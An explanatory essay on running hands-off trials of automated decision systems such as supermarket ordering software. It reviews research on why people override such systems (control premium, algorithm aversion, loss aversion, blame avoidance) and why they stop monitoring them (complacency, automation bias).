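# Leaving an automated decision system alone: why people step in, why they stop watching, and how to run a trial without human interference

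## Automated decision systems, the people who watch them and hands-off trials

An automated decision system is software that makes and carries out a series of decisions, such as orders, trades, doses or code changes, without a person making each one. Suppose a supermarket chain lets software place every order for chilled ready meals for twelve weeks to find out whether it can do the job unaided. In the third week, the manager of one shop sees an order for 90 lasagnes. Her shop sold 60 the week before, so the order looks wrong to her, and any unsold lasagnes will be thrown away.

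She may be right, because roadworks outside the shop that aren't in the software's data could be about to halve her trade. Or the software may have allowed for something she overlooked, such as the shelf being empty from Friday evening, which would mean the 60 sales understate what customers would have bought. She can't tell from the screen which is the case.

If the manager reads the list, counts the stockroom and leaves the order as it is, she is monitoring, which means checking what the system does or achieves without changing it. An intervention is any human act during operation that changes what the system does. Pausing the software, editing its instructions and restarting it all count, even if staff see them as routine upkeep. Changing the 90 to 50 would be an override, an intervention that replaces one of the system's decisions with a person's own. In a hands-off trial, the system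 runs for a fixed period and people may intervene only under stopping rules, which are conditions for halting the trial that its designer writes down before it starts. During such a trial, the manager may read the list every morning but may not change the order.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses "intervention" more narrowly, only for temporary acts after which the automated process resumes. It treats emergency shutdowns and lasting reconfiguration separately. The broader sense is safer for judging a trial, since a permanent change to a setting can alter the results far more than one corrected order.

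In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä studied twelve weeks of orders for packaged meat and ready meals in three shops of an upmarket European chain, where staff confirmed or changed the quantities that software proposed. In the raw counts, staff cut 14.6% of proposals when the product had not run out in the past week and 20.7% when it had. One would expect fewer cuts after a stockout. Özdemir and Tenhiälä favour censorship bias as the explanation, meaning that staff treat recorded sales as total demand even though an empty shelf had cut sales short. After they controlled for other influences, a recent stockout still raised the likelihood of a cut by about a fifth, roughly half the increase in the raw counts. Their model estimates the chance of a new stockout at 0.37 when staff cut an order after a recent stockout and 0.15 when they cut an order without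 one, though part of that gap comes from products that tend to run out whatever staff do.

People may also override a system because they have information it lacks. In interviews for *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, managers said they overrode the system when they expected a rise in demand that it had not yet detected. Incentives also influence overrides. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that store managers consistently modified automated order advice, and pointed out that a manager's incentives may differ from the cost target built into the system.

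### Three arrangements

A firm can divide work between software and staff in three ways, and the choice determines what it can learn. In an advisory arrangement, the system advises and a person decides. In a supervised one, the system acts and a person may override it. In a hands-off one, the system acts and nobody may override it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, so the software's capability does not dictate the choice.

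The same program can run under different levels of human control. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can wait for its user to approve each action or proceed on automatic approval. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and such agents. New users put the agent on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and granted it more autonomy as they gained experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Amazon reportedly now requires some of its engineers to get a more senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to a column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The line between advising and acting is also not always sharp in practice. The staff Özdemir and Tenhiälä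 studied had the formal power to decide every order, but they left about four in five proposals unchanged.

When software only advises, the results are evidence about the decisions people make with its help. An analyst can use the log of proposals to count how often staff disagree and in which direction, but sales and waste depend on the orders staff finally place. When the manager cuts a proposed order of 90 lasagnes to 50, the chain never sees what would have happened with 90. A good quarter may therefore reflect good proposals or alert staff who caught the bad ones.

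A trial in which people may override the system as they see fit measures its average outcome under supervision. This is the right figure for a chain that plans to keep its managers involved, but it is a poor estimate of how the software would perform alone. Dropping the overridden orders from the analysis does not fix this, because managers step in when an order looks odd, so the remaining orders are mostly ones they found plausible. Each override also changes the stock level from which the software calculates its next order, so an untouched order in week six may still reflect a human decision in week five.

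Only a hands-off trial measures the system-alone result, which is the average outcome if all the system's decisions stand. It doesn't measure what the managers would have added, and the chain bears the cost of every bad order that isn't bad enough to trigger a stopping rule.

*ORPR* (2025) describes a thirty-day trial in September 2025 in which the Chinese online retailer JD.com used a new model to order 331 snack products. To limit the confounding effect of human intervention, managers gave priority to products with a high automation rate, meaning that a large share of ordering decisions came from a model and went through. Holding costs were about 30% lower than for a matched group of products under the old algorithm. Compared with the same month a year earlier, holding costs rose 3.7% in the trial group and 22.05% in the matched group, a smaller but still large advantage. Choosing products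 this way reduces interference, but the result may not carry over to products whose orders staff often override, because those on which staff already accepted the old software's orders are probably easier to order.

Herrmann would object to going further. Using stock ordering as one of his examples, he argues that a person must be able to review an AI's order and adjust its timing or quantity before it goes through. This is a serious argument against running a system hands-off permanently. It is weaker against a time-limited trial with stopping rules, at least where the likely harm is waste and empty shelves, but it would be much stronger if the trial involved drug doses.

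### Stepping in too much and watching too little

People who supervise automated systems make two opposite errors, stepping in when they should leave the system alone and no longer checking it when they should. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse".

Algorithm aversion is one reason people step in. It means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, often after seeing the algorithm err. Özdemir and Tenhiälä credit the term to Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. The term doesn't cover a manager who overrides a poor ordering system, since doing so is part of her job.

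Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the harm from failures warrant, so a manager who glances at the order list once a week is not complacent if bad orders are rare and cost little. Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output without weighing other available evidence, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation into a river. A complacent manager never opens the order list, while a manager with automation bias opens it, knows that the stockroom is already full of lasagne, and still lets an order for more through because the software made it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping, says attention is central to both, and reports them in experts as well as novices.

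Most writers favor calibrated trust as the remedy, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Herrmann, drawing on Okamura and Yamada, describes over-trust as trust that exceeds a system's reliability and under-trust as trust that falls short of it. Calibration is harder because reliability varies with the task. Ordering software may do well in an ordinary week and badly in the week before Christmas, so a manager with one fixed level of trust will trust it too little or too much in one of them.

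### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why watching a machine that mostly works is harder than it looks. The short paper is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Its argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not think how to automate. In practice, this means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

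Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

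Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because its owners installed it to decide faster than the operator and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be reliable for choosing which ones to accept. The manager looking at 90 lasagnes is in a similar position.

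Operators who have only been watching a process take over badly because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but a sudden failure leaves no time for this. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running but has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most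 successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

This reasoning rests more on argument than on measurement, though experiments support parts of it. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. The argument may not fully apply to stock ordering. A shop manager does not watch a display for hours, and in the chain that Özdemir and Tenhiälä studied, goods arrived two to four days after the order, which leaves some time to think. The loss of practice does apply, and a hands-off trial could make it worse. If a stopping rule halts the trial after ten weeks, a manager who has placed no orders in that time must start again that day, when the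 stock is presumably already in a bad state.

### Both errors in one person

Screening out staff who meddle and staff who stop watching from a trial will not work well, because different events trigger the two errors and one person can encounter both. Bainbridge reports that operators stop monitoring effectively after a system has run well for a long time. She also describes an automated plant where operators took over the controls at night unless a manager stayed on site.

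Suppose the lasagne manager works under a supervised arrangement and can override the software. A visible mistake prompts her to step in. She sees an order for 90 lasagnes and its likely cost, but her screen doesn't show the software's error rate over thousands of other orders. If she cuts the order, nobody will learn whether 90 would have sold, so she loses evidence that could have corrected her. A long run of good results leads her to stop watching. With each morning that the list contains nothing odd, reading it seems less worthwhile, and once she stops, she will miss the errors that might have made her start again. By week ten she may be rewriting every lasagne order by hand without having looked at the soup orders since week four.

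*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a seminar abstract, reports a field experiment in which store managers departed from the software's orders most when its precision was high, which is when compliance would have helped most. They were more likely to comply when its precision was low. The abstract suggests that people rely on themselves when demand is easy to forecast and on the software when it is hard. It gives no figures and describes managers as a group, so it is only suggestive about any one of them.

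The designer of a hands-off trial must therefore first predict when staff will step in and when they will stop watching. Past records may show whether staff overrides improve results, which bears on whether it is worth keeping staff out. The designer then chooses what to measure and how to count the interventions that happen anyway, arranges the work so that people do not interfere, and writes the stopping rules before the software places its first order.

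## Predicting when people will step in

A manager who is barred from changing orders during a hands-off trial can still ask head office to pause the software, or enter a false stock count so that it orders less. The trial's designer therefore needs to predict how strongly staff will want to step in, and when. A bad order is the obvious trigger, but people also step in because they like to decide, have just seen a mistake, check so often that they keep seeing losses, or expect blame for doing nothing. Each cause should leave a different pattern in a log of overrides, so a chain that has already run the software under supervision can use its log to help make these predictions.

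### People pay to make the decision themselves

The control premium is the expected earnings a person gives up to make a decision themselves. It is hard to measure, because someone who refuses to delegate may expect to do better alone or dislike the risk of relying on another person. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) designed an experiment that separates the wish to decide from these other reasons.

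The experiment paired each "principal", who started with the right to decide, with an "agent". Whoever held that right chose one of two versions of a project and an effort level, which was also the percentage chance that the project would succeed. Higher effort cost more. Without knowing the agent's chosen effort, the principal named the lowest effort at which she would hand over the decision. If the agent's choice reached that minimum, the agent decided; otherwise, she did. Her best policy was to name the effort at which she was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away.

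At that point of indifference, each option amounts to a gamble. If she keeps the decision, her own choices set the odds and the prizes of a "control lottery". If she delegates, the agent's choices set those of a "delegation lottery". Later in the session, Bartling and colleagues showed her both gambles without any mention of delegation and asked for her certainty equivalent of each, which is the smallest sure payment she would take instead of the gamble. The control premium is then:

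control premium = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery

Suppose she values the delegation lottery at $10 and the control lottery at $9. She was indifferent between them when the control lottery came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth $1 to her.

*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020), which repeated the experiment in France and Japan, gives a fuller example in points. A principal picks an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points, so her control lottery pays 195 or 75 with equal chances. She sets the agent's minimum effort at 40, so her delegation lottery pays 190 with a 40% chance and 100 otherwise. If she would accept 140 points instead of the control lottery and 160 instead of the delegation lottery, her control premium is the difference, 20 points.

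On average, the principals in the original experiment valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. This premium grew with the money at stake and was larger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, which is when delegating ought to be easiest. People who had a high premium in one of the ten games tended to have a high one in the others, so Bartling and colleagues regard it as a fairly stable preference. A manager who insisted on placing her own orders last year will therefore probably want to do so again during a trial.

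*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a simpler test, in which participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given what participants believed about both people's chances, betting on themselves offered the higher expected earnings 56% of the time. They bet on themselves 65% of the time, and gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings.

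In both of these experiments, participants could either decide themselves or let another person decide. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, offered algorithms instead. Their 50 participants chose between two shapes, one of which won £10 or, in another block of trials, avoided a £10 loss. The winning shape was random, so nobody could do better than 50%. After practising, participants saw an algorithm's success rate and fee for each new pair, then either chose a shape themselves or paid the algorithm to choose.

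Delegating was the better option half the time, but participants delegated in only about 29% of trials. In the block with gains, they kept the choice in 47% of the trials where they should have delegated, but delegated in only 5% of the trials where they should have kept it. They were equally likely to delegate or choose for themselves when the algorithm's expected payoff was £8.15, which is £3.15 more than the £5 they could expect by guessing. This difference is the control premium, and for avoiding losses it was £4.18. Participants' belief that they picked the right shape 57% of the time explains part of these premiums. After allowing for that belief, the premiums were £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses.

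Participants also judged fairly accurately how often they had delegated when they should have. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were paying for control and paid anyway. If so, telling a shop manager that the software orders better than she does may not stop her from wanting to place the order herself. The study is small, though, and participants got no feedback on their choices in the delegation stage, whereas a manager gets plenty of feedback if she throws away unsold lasagnes every Sunday.

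People seem to pay a premium to keep a choice even when nobody else would take over the decision. In *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019), participants earned $1 for each word they found in a grid within 30 seconds and could buy an extra 30 seconds. Korting offered them gambles in which they might lose the option to buy more time, and asked what fixed price for the extra time they would accept instead. On average, their answers implied a premium of 9% to 32% over the option's monetary value to them. The premium rose almost in proportion to both the stakes and the probability of losing the choice. If this carries over to shops, a trial that takes away every ordering decision will meet more resistance than one that takes away a tenth of them, and resistance will be strongest where the orders are large.

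Freundt, Herz and Kopp found in *Choosing (not) to choose* that a majority of people value choosing for themselves, but a substantial minority are averse to it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value choosing less, or even prefer not to choose, when choosing is unpleasant or they don't want to be responsible for the result. For example, a manager may want to keep control of the Christmas order but be glad to let the system handle the weekly order for bin liners.

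Managers who override the software because they want to decide should change good orders as well as bad ones, and should not do so less often as the software's record improves. Many of their changes will probably be too small to matter, such as 60 to 58. A designer can also test for the premium directly before the trial. Suppose the chain pays a manager £1 whenever an order is within ten units of what customers wanted. She knows that the software achieves this 70% of the time and believes that she does so 60% of the time. Each time she chooses to place the order herself, she gives up 10p on average by her own estimate. A few dozen such choices would show how often she is willing to accept that loss.

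### Whether people distrust machines in particular

The evidence suggests that dislike of software is not why people step in. If it were, a designer might reduce interference by presenting the system differently or by putting a human name on its decisions.

Ferreira and colleagues ran the delegation experiment in three versions. In one, the agent was a person. In another, the agent was a computer program. In the third, a program decided on behalf of a person who only received the payoff. If people keep decisions because they dislike being subject to someone else or enjoy power over others, the premium should shrink when only a program is involved.

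Principals still valued the delegation lotteries more than the control lotteries when the only alternative was a program, by about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Comparing the versions of the experiment gave no clear sign that independence from others or power over them added to this gap. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the motive is self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. They note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, who used a different design, did find that independence mattered. The program in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment picked its effort level at random, so it was a poor stand-in for software that has learned from years of sales.

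In two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025, *Delegating in the Age of AI*) asked the same participants how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants underused both, even when they knew that both agents outperformed them. But they delegated more readily to the AI than to the human, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they distrusted machines in particular.

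This reluctance is not universal. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it maximised the expected payoff. Fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to infer their preferences from their earlier choices. Schaap asked people to trade control against other benefits and also found that their choices depended heavily on the context. A designer should therefore measure the wish for control on the task in question, among the people who currently do it. To distinguish this wish from distrust of software, the chain could offer managers the same hands-off arrangement with a well-regarded central buyer in place of the program. Managers who would resist the buyer just as much are objecting to the loss of control.

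### People react to errors they can see

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people respond to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In one task, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Only some participants first saw a statistical model make forecasts and learned how far off it was. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

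No forecast of lasagne sales is exact, so any ordering system will make mistakes that staff can see. A shop can therefore expect staff to override the software more often once they have watched it for a while than on the day it arrives, even if it orders better than they do.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even if only slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. The researchers also asked whether showing people how a model works could replace letting them change its output.

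Before making 20 predictions, participants in two of the groups had to choose whether to use the model for all of them. They knew that its average error was about 80 bikes, when average demand was 190. In the group that could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% in the group that could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. Half the participants had also seen charts showing how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. Among participants given the choice, 63.9% of those who had seen the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

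The group that could not change the predictions is the closest of these to a hands-off trial. Nearly half of it turned the model down before seeing it make any mistakes, so seeing errors cannot be the only reason people refuse. They may have doubted a model with a stated error of 80 bikes, or they may have wanted to make the predictions themselves. Refusing the model increased the error, which averaged 128 bikes in the group that couldn't change predictions and 110 in the group that could move them by up to 50. Another group, which saw every prediction and could change it freely, had an average error of 100, about as good as the group with limited changes.

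A hands-off trial cannot simply copy this remedy, because every adjustment is an intervention. The result does suggest what to expect from staff who are used to making small corrections and suddenly can't. An explanatory leaflet may not help much. Bohlen and colleagues found that their explanatory charts did little, though they showed the charts only once and did not check whether people had studied them, so better explanations might do more.

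Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants estimated quantities such as a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their estimates. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The preference weakened when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own judgement. National security professionals, who forecast for a living, gave the advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

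The two findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. People often prefer an algorithm to a stranger, as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf also found, and often prefer their own judgement to both. A shop manager is more like the professionals than the lay people, and her alternative to the software is her own judgement. Staff who say in a survey that they trust the software more than the regional office may still change the software's orders.

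If errors prompt people to step in, overrides will jump after a conspicuous mistake and then perhaps fade. A designer can check this by finding the worst orders in past records and counting overrides in the fortnight before and after each one. The count should include products that the mistake did not affect. After 30 lasagnes went in the bin, cutting the next lasagne order may be sensible because the fault could recur, but cutting the soup order that week is more likely to be a reaction to the mistake. The size of the jump will depend on the system. In the lottery experiment that TWI Kreuzlingen describes, a payoff of zero made people more likely to abandon the algorithm that imitated their preferences, but not the one that maximised expected payoff.

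### Frequent checking shows more losses

A system can lose money on many days without making any identifiable mistake. Suppose a trading program earns an average of $50 a day with a standard deviation of $500, and its daily results are independent and normally distributed. Over n days, its expected total is 50n dollars, with a standard deviation of only 500√n dollars because good and bad days partly cancel out. The chance of a loss over the n days is Φ(−0.1√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

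| Period | Average result | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $50 | $500 | 46% |
| 20-day month | $1,000 | $2,236 | 33% |
| 250-day year | $12,500 | $7,906 | 6% |

With the same program, someone who checks every evening sees about 115 losing days a year, while someone who checks once a year will usually see a profit. A single day's result is almost useless for telling a good program from a bad one, since a program that lost $50 a day on average would show a loss on 54% of days. Five losing days in a row are also weak evidence, because the profitable program has a roughly even chance of producing at least one such run in a trial of 60 trading days.

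Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, makes frequent checking worse. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used a separate gambling task to estimate that losses weigh a median of 1.51 times as much as equal gains. If the person watching the trading program counts each dollar lost as $1.50, the average daily check feels like a loss of about $38, while the average monthly check feels like a gain of about $760. That person could come to dislike the program if they checked it every evening, but happily keep it if they checked once a month.

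Gneezy and Potters (1997) tested this in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*. In each round, participants could bet part of a fixed sum on a gamble with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. The expected profit was about 17 cents per dollar staked. Some participants placed a bet and saw the result every round. Others fixed their bets for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. Those who saw every result bet about 50% of their money, and those who saw results in threes bet about 67%.

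In this design, the participants who saw fewer results also had fewer chances to change their bets. Bellemare and colleagues (2005) separated the two in *Myopic Loss Aversion* and found that showing results less often was enough to raise bets. This finding matters for a hands-off trial, where staff already cannot act and the designer can vary only what they see.

Professionals react the same way. In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) ran a field experiment that gave professional traders price information either frequently or infrequently. Those who received it infrequently invested 33% more in risky assets and earned 53% higher profits.

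These experiments measured how much people were willing to bet, and nobody in them was supervising software. It is a small inference that people would also switch off a program for the same reason, since betting less and switching off are both ways to escape a gamble that has started to feel bad. The inference applies best to trading and other work with noisy daily results. If it is right, people should step in after losing days whether or not the system did anything odd, and those who check results most often should step in most. Login records will usually show who checks most often. Hiding results from staff is one response, but it also removes their chance to notice a real fault.

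### Expecting blame for doing nothing

Some people step in because doing nothing would look worse if things went wrong. Psychologists use the term "action bias" for a preference for acting when waiting would do as well or better. The usual example is *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli and colleagues, 2007), which analysed 286 penalty kicks. Goalkeepers dived left or right for 94% of the kicks. They saved about 13% of penalties when they dived and 33% when they stayed in the middle. The proposed explanation is that everybody expects a dive, so a goalkeeper who stands still and concedes feels worse than one who dives the wrong way.

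The figure of 33% rests on only 18 kicks. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) had earlier studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues and found that goalkeepers stayed in the middle only about 2% of the time. But they found this broadly consistent with kickers and goalkeepers both choosing sensibly, since kickers would stop shooting down the middle if goalkeepers often stayed there. It is therefore less certain that diving is a mistake than that goalkeepers habitually do it, which is well established.

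*The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), by Zeelenberg and colleagues, examines a situation closer to a shop manager's. Participants considered football coaches who either changed their team or left it alone, and then lost. If the team had won its previous match, participants thought the coach who made changes would regret the defeat more. If it had lost that match, they thought the coach who left the team alone would feel more regret. Leaving things alone is thus the safe choice after a good week, but needs defending after a bad one.

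Suppose a shop has had empty shelves for a week, and the area manager asks what the shop manager did about it. "I let the software carry on" is a hard answer to give, even if it was the right decision. Overrides made to avoid blame should cluster after bad weeks and just before reviews, and they may have no consistent direction, since the point is to have done something. A designer can ask staff beforehand who gets blamed if they leave the system alone and it fails, and who gets blamed if they step in and make things worse. If they would be blamed only for leaving it alone, they will step in.

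### Overrating one's own influence

People may also step in because they think they can influence results they have no control over, which Langer (1975) named the illusion of control. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When later asked to sell their tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

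Later work casts doubt on the explanation. For *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it actually improved their chances. People might still want more money for a ticket they had picked, for example because they liked it, without believing it was luckier. The control premium shows a similar pattern. Participants in the shapes experiment overrated their guessing only slightly, and the premium remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Ferreira and colleagues measured the illusion of control separately, and the premium they found also remained after they adjusted for it.

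Shop managers do influence sales, so most interference should not be put down to a belief in magical influence over chance. But managers may overestimate their influence, since they never see how the orders they cut would have turned out. The designer can ask staff to predict how much waste their overrides save and compare the answers with past records, though those records need careful analysis to show whether overrides help.

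### Self-confidence greater than trust

Several of these causes work by changing how much a person trusts the system compared with herself. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose pumps they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Participants regularly rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand. They generally used the automation when their trust was higher than their self-confidence and took over when it was lower. Some people habitually leaned towards manual control whatever their ratings.

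Two managers with the same moderate trust in the ordering software can therefore behave differently if one is surer of her own judgement. A manager's confidence in herself relative to the software may also vary by product. Suppose she rates her trust in the software at six out of ten for every product, but rates her own judgement at eight for lasagne, which she has ordered for years, and four for soup, whose sales depend on the weather. She is likely to order the lasagne herself and leave the soup to the software.

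This may explain why the store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* departed most from the software's recommendations when its precision was high. They were probably also most confident in their own judgement then. Raising trust in the system may therefore not always be the remedy, because managers may be misjudging their own ability.

This cause is the easiest to check. Before the trial, staff can rate both quantities for each group of products, and the designer can subtract one rating from the other. Ratings are only opinions, so the designer should compare them with past overrides to see whether people stepped in more often when the difference was negative.

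### What insulin users did

People with type 1 diabetes who use an automated insulin system face the same choice, but with far higher stakes. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor continuously measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers, while the user still enters information such as the carbohydrates in a meal. Stepping in is sometimes right because too much insulin can be fatal.

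Tanenbaum, Iturralde and colleagues interviewed 32 people after a trial of a hybrid closed loop system (*Trust in hybrid closed loop among people with diabetes*, 2017). Those who tried to override the system did so when they did not trust it. Trust depended on the situation, the system and the person, and users who trusted the system felt less stress and spent less effort managing their diabetes. This fits Lee and Moray's finding, although interviews after the event cannot show whether low trust led to the overrides or whether people later explained them that way.

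Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019), in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, describe how such overrides happen. They interviewed 24 adults, adolescents and parents from another trial, before it began and again three months later. The algorithm in this trial recalculated the insulin dose every ten minutes. For the first few weeks, participants watched it closely, and one adult looked at the graphs about every five minutes. Some also stepped in. The same adult took extra insulin when the system seemed slow to bring glucose down, and a parent kept intervening whenever a child's glucose seemed about to fall too low.

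Both came to think they had made things worse. The algorithm learned each person's needs from several days of data, and their corrections became part of that data. The parent reported much better control once the interference stopped. So an override can affect later decisions by changing what a system learns, as well as by changing stock levels.

People changed their minds after seeing the system make sensible decisions for several weeks and respond to high or low glucose faster than they could. Learning how it worked also helped, especially for parents and people without a regular routine. Once they knew that the algorithm relied on data from the past few days, they understood why glucose control slipped at the start of a school holiday and no longer took it for a malfunction. The charts in the bike-rental experiment had no such effect, perhaps because people saw them only once, before there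 was anything to explain. The insulin users learned why the system was struggling on a day when they might otherwise have overridden it.

Frequent checking also seems to have built trust here, while frequent results made people more cautious in the investment experiments. A glucose graph shows what the algorithm did and how the body responded within hours, so a user can judge whether each action made sense. A trader who sees a $300 loss learns almost nothing about whether the program was right. Staff may therefore become calmer as they watch a system if they can see good reasons for its actions, but may not if they see only noisy results.

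Even people who give up more control seem to get used to it. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, users no longer had to give a dose at meals, and several had been very worried about giving up control. One said that people who have had diabetes for years come to believe only they can control it. By the end of eight weeks, all the interviewees had handed control over. However, they had volunteered to try a new device, and a manager whose shop was chosen for a trial by head office may be less patient.

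The interviews by Lawton and colleagues also give some idea of how well people predict their own behaviour. Before the trial, participants expected to check the system constantly at first and to override or disconnect it if they had any doubts, and they broadly did. They predicted their later behaviour less accurately. Most had expected to step back and let the system run, but after three months, although they now trusted it, most wanted to tell it things it could not know, such as a change of routine or how hard they were about to exercise. A shop manager who has stopped rewriting orders may likewise still want to report the roadworks outside, so the trial's designer has to decide beforehand whether to allow this.

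## Predicting when people will stop watching

A hands-off trial still needs someone to watch it. Suppose the supermarket chain will halt its trial if any shop throws away more than £400 of ready meals in a week. That rule only works if someone reads the waste figures. The people assigned to read them have other work, and on most mornings they will find nothing wrong. The trial's designer therefore needs to predict how long they will keep checking, and which failures they will miss even when they do.

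### How attention leaves a steady system

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

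After about 20 minutes, participants with a steady routine were substantially worse at catching what the routine missed than those with a changeable one. Some of the steady routines had low reliability, so people's attention may fade because a system is predictable, even if it isn't especially good. If so, a manager could stop reading the order list even though the software makes mistakes, as long as it makes them at a steady rate.

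The difference disappeared when participants had nothing to do except monitor. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display, because no session lasted longer than that.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. The review also found that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

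A designer should therefore expect the shop manager to stop reading the list in the weeks when her other work is heaviest, and can identify those weeks in advance from the delivery schedule and staff rota. A memo asking her to stay alert probably won't change this. Asking a deputy to read the list too is not a reliable fix either if both are busy at the same time.

### Missing answers and wrong answers

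People cope better when a system stops giving advice than when it gives wrong advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) asked participants to diagnose problems in a simulated process plant, some of them with a computerised aid. The aid gave perfect advice for several trials and then failed without warning, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

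While the aid worked, participants diagnosed problems faster, more accurately and with less effort. When the advice disappeared, they took longer and became somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, which they attribute to automation bias.

In the shop, a blank line where the lasagne order should be is like missing advice, and the manager will probably spot it, though perhaps late. An order for 45 lasagnes when customers will want 90 is like wrong advice, and it is harder to spot because 45 is a plausible number. A designer who relies on staff to catch failures should sort likely failures by how they will look on the screen, and assume that staff will miss most of those that look like ordinary orders. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when it is less confident. The manager would then at least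 know which lines to read.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that automation bias also affects decisions people make with AI, including medical diagnoses. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result, so the catch rate in one workplace is only a rough guide to the rate in another.

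### Drivers who had to be ready

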